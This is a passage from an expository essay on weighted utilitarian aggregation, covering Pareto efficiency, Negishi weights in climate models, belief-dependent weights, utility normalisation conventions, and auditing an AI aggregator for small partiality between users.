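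Applying the Pareto condition to groups doesn't guarantee equal weights either. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*, study rules that produce a ranking for every possible group. They require that if two groups with no members in common both find one option at least as good as another, the combined group does too, and that it strictly prefers that option if either group does. If people's preferences are varied enough, each person then has a single positive weight that applies in every group. Ana's weight can be 1.01 and Ben's 1 on their building's committee, but the same ratio must then hold on a committee for the whole street. Without the requirement about strict preference, a rule can also sort people into ranks and ignore everyone below the highest rank present in the group.

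A real AI system will probably violate some of these conditions occasionally. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that small violations of the Pareto condition still leave society's utility close to a weighted sum, so such a system can still be described as an aggregator with hidden weights.

### Every efficient point has its weights

Harsanyi's theorem is about a complete ranking of lotteries, but an auditor usually sees only a system's choices. Two simpler results connect weights to efficient choices directly.

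Any option that maximises a weighted sum with all-positive weights is efficient. Suppose x maximises the sum and some available y is better than x for someone and worse for no one. Every term in the sum is then at least as large for y as for x, and at least one is larger, so y has a larger total, which contradicts the choice of x. This argument works whether the weights are 1.01 and 1 or a million and 1. It can fail if a weight is zero. If Ana liked two gardens equally and Ben hated one of them, a system that counted only Ana could pick the one Ben hated.

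The converse result is that every efficient point maximises some weighted sum with non-negative weights, as long as the set of possible utilities is convex. Convexity means that if two combinations of utilities are possible, so is every point on the straight line between them. Here are the steps:

1. Let x be the utilities at an efficient point, and let B be the set of all combinations that give everyone strictly more than x does. No point of B is possible, since otherwise x would not be efficient.
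2. B and the set of possible utilities are two convex sets that don't overlap, so a flat boundary separates them. In terms of weights, there are numbers w₁, …, wₙ, not all zero, for which the weighted sum at any point of B is at least as large as at any possible point.
3. None of these numbers is negative. If Ben's were, we could move through B by raising his utility without limit, and the weighted sum would eventually fall below that of a possible point.
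4. Points of B come as close to x as we like, so the weighted sum at x is also at least as large as at any possible point. So x maximises it.

Critch (2017) proves a version of this in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* for a machine that serves two people. The paper uses a slightly looser definition of Pareto efficiency, under which a policy is inefficient only if another is better for both people. The set of possible utilities is convex in this setting because the machine can choose between policies at random at the start.

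Without randomisation, an efficient option may not maximise any weighted sum of utilities. Suppose Ana and Ben can have utilities of (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.4, 0.4). The compromise, (0.4, 0.4), is efficient, but it never has the highest weighted sum. If the weights add up to 1, it scores 0.4, while the option that favours the person with the larger weight scores at least 0.5. If the system can toss a coin between the other two options, each person's expected utility is 0.5, so the compromise is no longer efficient.

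As an example of a whole frontier, suppose an AI system divides 100 hours of workshop time a month between Ana and Ben, and each person's utility is the square root of the fraction of the hours they get. Half the hours give a utility of about 0.707. If Ana's weight is w and Ben's is 1, the weighted sum of their utilities is largest when Ana's fraction is w²/(w² + 1).

| Ana's weight | Ana's hours | Ben's hours | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
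|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 1.01 | 50.5 | 49.5 | 0.711 | 0.704 |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 0.894 | 0.447 |
| 10 | 99 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 99.99 | 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.010 |

Every row is efficient, even the last, a near-dictatorship in which Ben gets 36 seconds a month. A test for efficiency would accept that row but reject an equal split of 45 hours each, because it leaves the workshop empty for the other ten.

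A smooth frontier does make it easier for an auditor to infer the weight. In this example, Ana's weight equals her utility divided by Ben's, so an auditor who knew the utilities could calculate the weight from a single month's hours. With a short list of options, as in the courtyard, many different weights lead to the same choice.

### Efficiency and steady favouritism

Efficiency does limit partiality when a system makes many decisions. Suppose the system gives Ana 80 hours in January and 20 in February, with Ben getting the rest. Each person's utility over the two months is 0.894 + 0.447, or about 1.34. If they had 50 hours each in both months, each would get 1.41, so the alternating split is inefficient. But giving Ana 80 hours in both months is efficient. Her utility is then 1.79 and Ben's is 0.89, and no other division would raise one without lowering the other.

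In this example, an efficient system has to keep the ratio of the weights constant from month to month, but that ratio can have any value, so the system can consistently favour one person and still be efficient. A system whose favouritism keeps changing direction misses opportunities for both people to gain. Making an erratic system more efficient could therefore remove its inconsistencies but leave a fixed bias towards Ana.

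### Negishi weights in climate models

Climate economists have used unequal weights for decades in models that recommend how much to cut emissions. Many of these models divide the world into regions and maximise the sum of the regions' welfare over time. They assume that an extra dollar adds more to a poor person's welfare than to a rich person's. With equal weights, the best plan would include moving income from rich regions to poor ones until incomes were equal.

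To prevent this, modellers give richer regions larger weights, called Negishi weights after the economist Takashi Negishi. *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (Stanton, 2010) describes the procedure. Modellers first run the model with no trade or transfers between regions. For each period, they then set every region's weight to the inverse of its marginal utility, the welfare it gets from one more dollar per person. Finally, they rerun the model with those weights fixed. A dollar now counts the same in every region, so moving it from a rich region to a poor one brings no gain.

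If utility is the logarithm of consumption, a common choice, the Negishi weight is proportional to consumption. Take two regions with equal populations, one with $50,000 of consumption per person and the other with $5,000, so that the weights are ten to one. Suppose a policy costs each person in the rich region $100 and saves each person in the poor region $50. The loss in utility is about 0.002 and the gain about 0.01, so the policy raises total utility under equal weights. With Negishi weights the loss counts ten times as much, as 0.02, and the policy lowers the weighted total. Pareto efficiency doesn't rule out either adopting or rejecting the policy, because each decision is better for one of the regions.

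The theoretical basis for the weights is Negishi's 1960 proof that a competitive market equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of utilities, with each person's weight inversely proportional to their marginal utility. Lang (2025) explains in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* that the weights can therefore be defended as a way to simulate what markets would do if they also priced carbon efficiently, not as a judgement about what is fair. William Nordhaus, who helped to build RICE, one of the best-known of these models, wrote that if the existing distribution of wealth is ethically unacceptable, the maximisation is "purely algorithmic". There are also practical reasons for using the weights. Large transfers between countries seemed politically unrealistic, and the weights produce a single worldwide carbon price, which cuts emissions at the lowest monetary cost. One group of modellers,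 quoted by Stanton, feared that without the weights climate change "would be drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment".

Stanton objects that such a model treats welfare as more valuable in richer regions. She also finds it inconsistent that the models count a dollar for less when it goes to a richer generation, but not when it goes to a richer region in the same generation. She criticises the lack of transparency too, because modellers tend to describe the weights in technical terms, such as equalising "the shadow price of capital", and she thinks it extremely likely that most people who use the results don't know about the weights.

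Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* column on Stanton's article argues that the weights do harm even if transfers really are impossible, because good policy would still count everyone's utility equally and so would differ from what the weighted models recommend. Lang calculates the difference by adding the ban on transfers to RICE as a constraint and leaving the weights equal. With a single worldwide carbon price, the best price in 2025 is about 15% higher than under Negishi weights. If prices can differ between regions, rich regions pay more and poor ones less, and total emissions are 21% lower.

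Lang proves that equal weights make climate policy stricter, by raising the worldwide carbon price, if and only if poorer countries prefer a higher price than richer countries do. In RICE they do, mainly because of Africa, whose preferred price is more than twice that of the United States. Africa has the highest marginal damages and the fastest population growth.

The defence of Negishi weights is good for simulating markets but much weaker when someone presents the result as the best policy, since Lang's method respects the same political limits without giving anyone less weight. Some defenders reply that governments can address fairness separately through transfers. Lang answers that the efficient amount of emission cuts depends on how wealth is distributed, because richer people will generally pay more to avoid climate damage.

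These weights aren't small, and they aren't arbitrary in the sense used here, because people have given reasons for them. An anonymity test wouldn't detect them, because two regions that exchanged their entire economic positions would exchange weights too. Stanton suggests publishing each model's results with and without the weights, which would reveal more. The same comparison would be easy for any AI system whose aggregation weights somebody has written down.

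Even the efficiency of these models is in doubt. Negishi's original weights stay constant over time, but RICE recalculates them for each period. Lang reports later work showing that the recalculation distorts people's choices between saving and spending, so the result isn't Pareto efficient. It leaves out trades across time that would benefit everyone, as the changing split of workshop hours did.

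### When beliefs differ, weights have to move

The argument for constant weights assumes that people agree about how likely things are. Critch shows that if they don't, an efficient system may have to change its weights as events unfold.

His example is a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Each knows that the other disagrees, and neither is persuaded. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this second arrangement, which is in effect a bet.

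A robot that applied fixed weights after seeing the colour could not carry out the bet. If Alice had between one-third and two-thirds of the total weight, the robot would split the cake whatever the colour. If she had more than two-thirds, it would always give her the whole cake, and if she had less than one-third, it would always give the whole cake to Bob. At exactly one-third or two-thirds, it could either split the cake or give it all to the person with more weight, but it still couldn't reach 27 for both.

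Critch proves that an efficient policy multiplies each person's starting weight by the probability which that person gave to what the machine has since observed:

current weight = starting weight × probability the person gave to the observations

The probabilities take the machine's own actions as given. If Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now counts nine times as much as Bob. The machine must also use each person's own beliefs to estimate how much an action would benefit them. If everyone has the same beliefs, the multipliers are equal, so the ratios between weights never change and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weights.

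Much smaller disagreements can produce a weight like Ana's. If Ana gives an event a probability of 50.5%, Ben gives it 50%, and it happens, equal weights become 1.01 to 1. Seventy such events in a row would double her weight relative to his.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent that follows this rule and put it in a grid world with two goals. One person wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move fails with a probability of 0.2. In a world where moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each successful move multiplied the first person's relative weight by 1.25, and after eight moves, when that weight had grown about sixfold, the agent turned towards goal 1. In a world where moves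 could fail, the first move failed. This reduced the first person's weight to zero, because they had believed failure was impossible, and the agent went to goal 2.

The experiment also tracked the reward the losing person expected at each step. The person who wanted goal 2 expected a high reward until just before the agent turned towards goal 1. Desai and colleagues worry that people in this position may want to abandon the arrangement.

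There are good reasons not to build every shared AI system this way. Alice and Bob both like the bet only because their beliefs conflict, and they can't both be right to expect 27. Whatever the colour turns out to be, the bet produces a total utility of 30, while splitting the cake produces 40. A designer who cares about equal weight could reasonably refuse to arrange the bet. Critch also points out that people may exaggerate their beliefs to gain influence, and that someone who knows the other person has better information should learn from it instead of betting against it.

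Because of this result, an auditor can't treat unequal weights late in a system's life as proof that the weights started unequal. The name-swap test, which presents the same situation twice with the people's identities exchanged, would have to exchange their past predictions as well as their preferences. If the predictions are on record, the auditor can also calculate the ratio of starting weights by dividing the current ratio by the ratio of the predictions. Alice's and Bob's predictions had a ratio of 9 to 1, so a current ratio of 9 to 1 after the red cake means they started with equal weights. A current ratio of 9.09 to 1 would mean that Alice started with one per cent extra. This method only works if people state their beliefs before the events. Otherwise, a system's owner could justify favouring almost anyone by claiming that the person had predicted well.

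## In what units can everyone's weight be equal?

A welfare weight means nothing on its own, because rescaling a person's utilities has the same effect as changing that person's weight. If an auditor doubles every number in Ben's row of the courtyard table and halves his weight, every choice stays the same.

This happens because many different sets of numbers represent the same preferences. If a function u represents Ben's choices between lotteries, so does a + bu for any number a and any positive b. Adding a changes every option's total by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which option the aggregator chooses. Multiplying u by b has the same effect as multiplying Ben's weight by b, so we can infer only the product of weight and unit from an aggregator's choices.

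An auditor can still observe an exchange rate between people's preferences. *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (Börgers and Choo, 2017) defines one that needs no common unit. If one percentage point of probability moves from Ben's worst option to his best, in a way that leaves everyone else indifferent, the rate is the number of percentage points that would have to move from Ana's best option to her worst for the planner to be indifferent overall. If the rate is one, the planner gives Ana and Ben equal weights on the 0-to-1 scale. On a different scale, the same choices would correspond to unequal weights.

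### Giving everyone the same range

The 0-to-1 scale of the courtyard tables is an example of range normalisation. Relative utilitarianism adds up utilities on this scale with equal weights. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, show that it is the only rule that satisfies a weakened version of Kenneth Arrow's axioms for social choice. The main axiom they weaken is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which society's ranking of the garden and the playground may depend only on how people rank those two. They argue that preferences can show that Ana wants the garden more strongly than Ben wants the playground only if we also look at how each of them compares the two projects with other options. Any rule that uses these comparisons violates the axiom, so Dhillon and Mertens remove the part that makes strength of preference irrelevant.

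Börgers and Choo derive the same rule from three conditions on exchange rates, along with a Pareto condition:

- Separability: the rate between Ana and Ben depends only on their own preferences. This excludes giving Ana extra weight because her tastes are unusual in the group.
- Invariance: the rate stays the same when people change their minds only about redundant options, which everyone regards as equivalent to some lottery over the other options. With separability, this implies that people's weights can't depend on what they want, so a planner can't discount Ben for having bad taste.
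- Anonymity: the rule treats everyone symmetrically, which makes the constant weights equal.

Their proof needs at least three people and more than six times as many options as people. They present the conditions as a description of how a planner might choose and take no position on whether the conditions are fair.

Karni and Weymark do make a moral case. Their requirement that equally strong opposing preferences cancel out, which they call the impartiality axiom, leads to equal weights as follows:

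1. Score each lottery for each person by finding an equally good gamble between that person's best and worst options. If Ana is indifferent between the playground and a 20% chance of the garden, with the workshop otherwise, the playground scores 0.2 for her.
2. Measure the strength of a preference by the difference between two scores.
3. Find a pair of lotteries that matters only to Ana and another that matters only to Ben. Suppose that Ana's scores differ by 0.6 and Ben's by 0.3.
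4. Replace the better of Ana's two lotteries with an even mixture of both, which halves her difference to 0.3. Then let a coin toss decide whether Ana's pair or Ben's applies. This produces two new lotteries, and moving from one to the other gains Ana 0.15, costs Ben 0.15 and affects nobody else.
5. By the axiom, society is indifferent between these two lotteries, so 0.15 times Ana's weight equals 0.15 times Ben's.

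The moral judgement is in the second step, which treats a difference of 0.15 as equally important for everyone. Karni and Weymark follow the economist Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that the assumption of equal capacity for satisfaction rests "upon ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration". They ask why we shouldn't use the square root of the difference for one person and its cube for another, and admit that their answers are contentious. One answer is that, under their measure, if Ana's gain from a change equals Ben's loss, the two remain equal when the change has only a 10% chance of happening.

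Range normalisation has a well-known weakness, which Karni and Weymark acknowledge: adding an option can reverse society's ranking of the others. Suppose somebody suggests a sauna for the courtyard. Measured from his worst option, Ben likes it twice as much as the playground. Ana and Chloe each like it no better than their own worst option. Ben's best option is now the sauna, so his other utilities halve:

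| | Garden | Playground | Workshop | Sauna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Chloe | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1.15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The playground used to win by 1.5 to 1.3, but now the garden wins. For the three original projects, suggesting the sauna had the same effect as halving Ben's weight. In the near-tie, even a new option that Ben likes only 2% more than the playground would make the garden win. An auditor who left that option off the list would see what looks like a small bias against Ben.

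### Giving everyone the same spread

Range normalisation also ignores everything between the best and worst options. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, think this gives some people far too much influence. They write mainly about weighing moral theories under uncertainty, but the mathematics is the same as for weighing people. In their example, Sophie has 1% confidence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. Range normalisation makes lying as bad on the first theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the second, so the prohibition on lying prevails despite her 1% confidence in it. Similarly, a neighbour who finds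 every project either fine or unacceptable could outweigh one whose scale includes a few extreme possibilities that almost never arise.

They propose variance normalisation, which rescales everyone's utilities to have the same variance, and therefore the same standard deviation. Suppose that Ana and Ben have to choose a colour for their shared front door. Ana wants blue and doesn't care about the rest, while Ben ranks all four colours at even intervals:

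| | Blue | White | Green | Yellow | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.433 |
| Ben | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.373 |

Range normalisation puts Ana's and Ben's utilities on the same 0-to-1 scale, so blue and yellow tie at 1. Variance normalisation divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation. Compared with the 0-to-1 scale, this gives Ben 0.433/0.373, or about 1.16, times Ana's weight, so yellow wins.

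The argument for variance starts from the idea that everyone should have an equal say. People who value all the options equally have no influence on the sum, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues measure people's say by how far their utilities are from being equal. With four options, a person's utilities are the coordinates of a point in four-dimensional space. The nearest point with equal coordinates has the person's average utility in every position. For Ana the average is 0.25, and the distance is

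√(0.75² + 0.25² + 0.25² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.866.

For Ben it is about 0.745. With a fixed number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal standard deviations mean equal distances.

This argument depends on using Euclidean distance. Measuring distance by the largest difference in any one coordinate gives range normalisation instead, and adding up the differences gives normalisation by the average distance from the median. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find Euclidean distance the most natural because it treats all directions alike, but they admit it isn't obviously correct.

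Their second argument uses voting power, the chance that a person's vote is decisive, but they adjust it for how much the person gains from being decisive. Applied to people, equal say then means that the same tiny increase in weight would raise each person's expected utility by the same amount, before we know what the others want. Only variance normalisation has this property when the same scale measures both the gain and the influence. Without the adjustment, the method that equalises voting power is based on the average difference between two options.

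Other conventions would give Ana and Ben quite different weights:

| What the convention makes equal | Ana | Ben | Ben's weight if Ana's is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 0.433 | 0.373 | 1.16 |
| Average distance from the median | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.75 |
| Average difference between two options | 0.5 | 0.556 | 0.9 |
| Best minus average | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
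| Average minus worst | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject the last two because they treat mirror-image preferences differently. For example, equalising best minus average would give someone who dislikes only one of four colours three times the weight of someone who likes only one. Even under the first four conventions, Ben's weight ranges from 0.75 to 1.16, so the choice of convention can change his weight many times more than a 1% partiality would. If the system normalised by standard deviation and gave Ana 1% extra weight, an auditor who assumed range normalisation would conclude that it favoured Ben by 15%.

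The problem with variance normalisation is that it depends on how the options are listed. If the paint shop stocks two identical tins of blue and the system counts them as separate options, Ben's weight relative to Ana's rises from 1.16 to 1.26. If the duplicate is yellow instead, his relative weight falls to 1.03. Range normalisation gives the same weights in all three cases. Variance normalisation violates Börgers and Choo's invariance condition because a duplicate is a redundant option, and adding it changes the weights.

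Cotton-Barratt and colleagues respond to the problem by giving each option a probability, taken from the decision-maker's beliefs before any evidence. They also recommend normalising across all the decisions that might arise instead of within each one. When a decision has only two options, normalising within it puts the same gap between those options for everyone who isn't indifferent. The sum then becomes a majority vote, and majorities can prefer the garden to the playground, the playground to the workshop and the workshop to the garden. Normalising across decisions avoids such cycles and allows one decision to matter more to Ana than to Ben.

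The drawback is that someone has to know where the courtyard projects fall among everything else that Ana and Ben might face. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this because they want a standard of correct choice, not a practical procedure. An auditor, who does need a procedure, would probably have to settle for a published list of decisions and their probabilities.

Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi use another convention in their theorem about groups. They assume that everyone agrees on the direction of at least one comparison, and fix everyone's scale by giving that comparison the value 1. The weights are then unique apart from a common factor. The neighbours could use a repair to the front gate as their benchmark. New or duplicate projects would then no longer change anyone's scale. But if Chloe cares about the gate twice as much as the others do, this convention halves her influence on everything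 else.

People can lie strategically under any of these conventions. In the near-tie, Ana can get the garden by claiming to dislike the playground as much as the workshop, which lowers the playground's total from 1.5 to 1.3. Stuart Armstrong notes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that no Pareto-efficient, non-dictatorial normalisation can prevent such lying or make the result independent of irrelevant alternatives. He also writes that his search with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord in a sense failed, because no normalisation was clearly best.

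### Adding up life satisfaction in the UK

Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues applied variance normalisation to real people in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025). They recruited 300 people to represent the UK population by age, sex and political affiliation. Participants read descriptions of five lives, ranging from a very happy one to one with serious health problems and loneliness. They then chose between a certain outcome and gambles that could turn out better or worse, first for themselves and then as policymakers choosing between equal and unequal outcomes for a population. These choices gave each participant a utility curve for life satisfaction.

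To add up the curves, the researchers divided each one by its standard deviation across the current distribution of life satisfaction in the UK. Citing Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, they describe this as giving each curve equal "voting" power. They then calculated the level of satisfaction that, if everyone had it, would produce the same total utility as the current distribution. This level was 6.99 out of 10 using people's choices for themselves and 6.53 using their choices as policymakers. Both are below the UK average of 7.45 because most participants were averse to both risk and inequality.

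The reference distribution affects how much each participant counts. About 6% of people in the UK report a satisfaction below 5. Consider a participant who cares only about avoiding those levels, with a utility of 0 below 5 and 1 everywhere else. The standard deviation of this curve is about 0.24. If the share of people below 5 doubled to 12%, the standard deviation would rise to 0.32, and the normalisation would shrink the participant's curve by about a quarter. The participant would count for less because the problem they cared about had become more common, even though their views hadn't changed.

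### Is there a fact about whose gain is larger?

Many economists have denied that a correct scale exists. Robbins wrote in 1932 that there is "no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people", and Arrow thought that such comparisons had no meaning. William Stanley Jevons had earlier suggested that one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another without anyone being able to tell. If all of Ana's pleasures and pains were a thousand times as intense as Ben's, she would still make the same choices.

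*Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List, 2002) classifies comparisons by which rescalings of people's utilities leave them unchanged. Adding up utilities requires comparable gains, so everyone must share a unit, although each person can have a different zero. Max-min rules require comparable levels, since they depend on who is worst off. If each person's utilities can have their own zero and unit, neither comparison is meaningful.

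List accepts that the evidence doesn't settle which scale is right, even if it includes ideal measurements of people's faces and brains, but he thinks comparisons are still possible. He compares the problem to translation. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that everything a speaker says and does is compatible with several conflicting translations, yet people translate successfully because conventions settle which translation to use. Likewise, people could agree to give certain conditions the same moral significance for everyone, or to treat some observable response as a fixed measure of utility. Range normalisation is a convention of the first sort, and its conditions are each person's best and worst options.

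Others have looked for the missing unit in people's preferences. In *Weighted Utilitarianism*, Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) revive a nineteenth-century proposal by the economist Francis Edgeworth to count in just-noticeable differences, the smallest changes a person can detect. They argue that these differences can be measured from consumer choices alone. But this might give extra weight to people with finer perception, such as someone who can distinguish twenty shades of blue rather than five.

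Another tradition, going back to Harsanyi, asks people whether they would rather be Ana with a garden or Ben with a playground. People may answer such questions differently, and Greaves and Lederman (2017) show in *Aggregating extended preferences* that combining their answers leads to a problem like Arrow's. They recommend avoiding it by giving up the independence of irrelevant alternatives, as Dhillon and Mertens do. Gandjour (2024) reviews several newer models for comparing strength of preference between people in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons* and concludes that none of them makes this possible.

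The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that if well-being is the satisfaction of preferences, the 0-to-1 scale is the only way to compare it between people. He thought this scale unfair and concluded that well-being must be something else. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that Hausman's arguments for the first claim fail. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also reject that claim, because variance normalisation is an alternative.

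Jacob Nebel's *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (2022) defends weighted sums without comparing one person's well-being with another's. It treats Harsanyi's weights as constants with units, like those in physics, instead of pure numbers. Ana's weight converts her well-being into social value, and Ben's converts his. The sum is then meaningful, but if the two weights have different units, they can't be compared for equality, just as a metre can't be compared with a kilogram.

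The sceptics probably go too far, because nobody seriously doubts that a broken leg is worse for Ana than a dull door colour is for Ben. But an audit for small partiality needs far more precise comparisons. To detect an extra weight of one per cent by comparing utilities, the auditor would have to know the relative size of people's units to within one per cent, and none of these replies provides close to that precision.

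### Exchanging whole preferences

An auditor can avoid the problem by exchanging Ana's and Ben's entire preferences, including their attitudes to lotteries, and leaving everything else the same. In the front door example, Ben would want only blue and Ana would rank all four colours. If the system's choice changes, that choice depends on who holds which preferences. The auditor doesn't have to judge whose gain is larger, so even Robbins could accept the result. This test applies the anonymity axiom to preferences instead of utilities.

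Suppose a range-normalised system gives Ana a weight of 1.01 and Ben a weight of 1. It chooses blue by 1.01 to 1 before the exchange and yellow by the same margin afterwards, so the auditor detects the partiality.

With variance normalisation, a single exchange would not reveal the same extra weight, because Yellow wins both before the exchange (1.16 to 1.01) and after it (1.17 to 1). The test still doesn't need a common scale, but it can detect a small partiality only if the decision is a near-tie on the system's own scale, which the auditor may not know.

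Exchange rates solve this problem too, provided the system's choices follow a weighted sum. The auditor can offer the system lotteries over the colours and adjust the probabilities until it switches from one to another. This gives the rate at which it trades chances for the person who wants only blue against chances for the person who ranks all four. Let s be the extra weight that the system's normalisation gives to the second kind of preference, and let w be Ana's weight relative to Ben's. The rate is s/w before the exchange and s × w after it. Dividing the second by the first gives w², so the normalisation cancels out:

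| System's normalisation | Rate before | Rate after | After ÷ before | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range (s = 1) | 0.990 | 1.010 | 1.020 | 1.01 |
| Standard deviation (s = 1.16) | 1.150 | 1.174 | 1.020 | 1.01 |

The auditor can therefore measure Ana's extra weight without knowing or approving of the system's scale. If her extra weight varies with her preferences, the square root is the geometric mean of her weights under the two sets.

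Someone who believes that intensities are real and comparable could object that this test exchanges too little. If Ana's feelings are one per cent stronger than Ben's, a system that counted everyone's feelings equally would give her preferences 1.01 times the weight of his and fail the test. Karni and Weymark would say that such differences in capacity shouldn't count. A reader who disagrees can still use the test, because the designers of a system that fails it would then need to produce evidence that Ana feels more strongly.

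An exchange also can't show whether the normalisation is fair. A system that normalises by standard deviation passes the test even though it gives 16% more weight to someone who ranks all four colours than to someone who cares only about blue. If people who have lived in the building longer tend to have more detailed preferences, they will win more of the close decisions.

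## How much can a small extra weight change the outcome?

On the courtyard's 0-to-1 scale, Ana's 1% extra weight lowered the total utility in the near-tie by only 0.3%, but it lowered Ben's utility by more than half the distance between his best option and his worst. In general, a small extra weight can reduce the group's total utility only slightly, but it can reduce one person's utility by almost the full distance between their best and worst options.

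### The total loss has a ceiling

If nobody's utility is negative and every weight lies between 1 − e and 1 + e, the aggregator's choice has at least (1 − e)/(1 + e) of the highest equal-weight total. This follows from the definition of a weighted sum. Let x be the option the aggregator chooses and y the option with the highest equal-weight total. Let T be an option's equal-weight total and W its weighted total.

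1. No weight is above 1 + e, so (1 + e)T(x) is at least W(x).
2. The aggregator chose x, so W(x) is at least W(y).
3. No weight is below 1 − e, so W(y) is at least (1 − e)T(y).
4. Therefore (1 + e)T(x) is at least (1 − e)T(y), and dividing gives the bound.

For e = 0.01 the bound is 0.99/1.01, or 98%. For e = 0.1 it is 82%. In general, the bound is the smallest weight divided by the largest. In the near-tie that ratio was 1/1.01, so the garden's total had to be at least 1.485.

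An outcome close to the worst case is possible. Suppose 1,000 people each value one project at 1 and the others at 0. The 500 people with a weight of 0.99 all want the playground. Of the 500 with a weight of 1.01, 491 want the garden and nine want the workshop. The garden wins by 495.9 to 495. With equal weights, it would have lost to the playground by 491 to 500, so its equal-weight total is 98.2% of the best available.

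Researchers who compare voting rules call this kind of loss distortion. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) defines it as the best option's welfare divided by the welfare the rule achieves, in the worst case over voter populations. By the same measure, weights within one per cent of equality have a distortion of at most 1.02. This bound also holds over repeated decisions. An AI system that keeps at least 98% of the best total in each of ten thousand courtyards also keeps at least 98% of the best total over all of them.

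The percentage depends on where zero is. Suppose one option gives Ana and Ben 0.5 each, and another gives Ana 100 and Ben −101. With weights of 1.01 for Ana and 0.99 for Ben, the system chooses the second option by 1.01 to 1, and the equal-weight total falls from 1 to −1. A bound on the absolute loss avoids this problem. Let gᵢ be what person i would gain by moving from the system's choice to the equal-weight winner, and write that person's weight as 1 + dᵢ. The system's choice has the highest weighted total, so the sum of (1 + dᵢ)gᵢ is at most zero. The total loss, which is the sum of the gᵢ, is therefore at most the sum of −dᵢgᵢ. That sum is at most e times the sum of the absolute values of the gᵢ.

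In the large-stakes example, those gains and losses add up to 201, so the loss could be at most 2.01. The actual loss was 2. On a 0-to-1 scale, nobody can gain or lose more than 1, so the average loss per person is never more than e.

### One person's loss does not

The ceiling on the total says nothing about who bears the loss. Dividing a fixed resource shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose an AI system has 100 units of something to share between Ana and Ben, and a person who gets c units has a utility of

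c^(1−h)/(1−h), or log c when h = 1.

The number h measures how quickly extra units lose their value. With h = 0, utility is linear, so the hundredth unit is worth as much as the first. The square-root utility in the earlier workshop example has h = 0.5.

To derive the best division, start with the value of a little more. A small extra amount raises a person's utility at the rate c^(−h), and raises the weighted sum at the rate w × c^(−h). If this rate were higher for Ana than for Ben, the system could increase the sum by moving something from Ben to Ana. At the best division the two rates are therefore equal, which gives

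Ana's units ÷ Ben's units = (Ana's weight ÷ Ben's weight)^(1/h).

With any number of people, shares are proportional to w^(1/h). *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) contains the same transformation in its rule for a planner who divides a society's consumption. The exponent matters a great deal when h is small. With weights of 1.01 and 1, the division is:

| h | Ana's units | Ben's units |
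|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 50.2 | 49.8 |
| 1 | 50.2 | 49.8 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.1 | 52.5 | 47.5 |
| 0.01 | 73.0 | 27.0 |
| 0 (linear) | 100 | 0 |

At h = 0.01, the weight ratio of 1.01 becomes 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7. Ben loses 46% of his units, while the equal-weight total falls by only 0.1%. When utility is linear, every division of the 100 units has the same equal-weight total, so even the slightest extra weight for the other person leaves Ben with nothing, and the total doesn't fall at all.

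In a larger group, a slightly low weight can take away most of one person's share while barely benefiting anyone else. If 100 people share 100 units with h = 0.01, and one person has a weight of 0.99 while the rest have a weight of 1, that person gets 0.37 units instead of an equal share of 1. Everyone else gets 0.6% more than an equal share.

Network engineers use the same family of utilities to divide bandwidth between connections. In *Lower Bounds for the Fair Resource Allocation Problem*, Allybokus, Avrachenkov and colleagues (2018) explain that h = 0 maximises total throughput, h = 1 gives proportional fairness, and very large h gives something close to a max-min rule. They also prove a lower bound on what each connection receives. Applied to Ana and Ben, this bound guarantees Ben 49.75 units when h is 1 or more. At h = 0.1, it guarantees him only 0.09 units, far below the 47.5 he actually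 gets. The bound therefore gives a person a useful guarantee only if h is known to be large enough.

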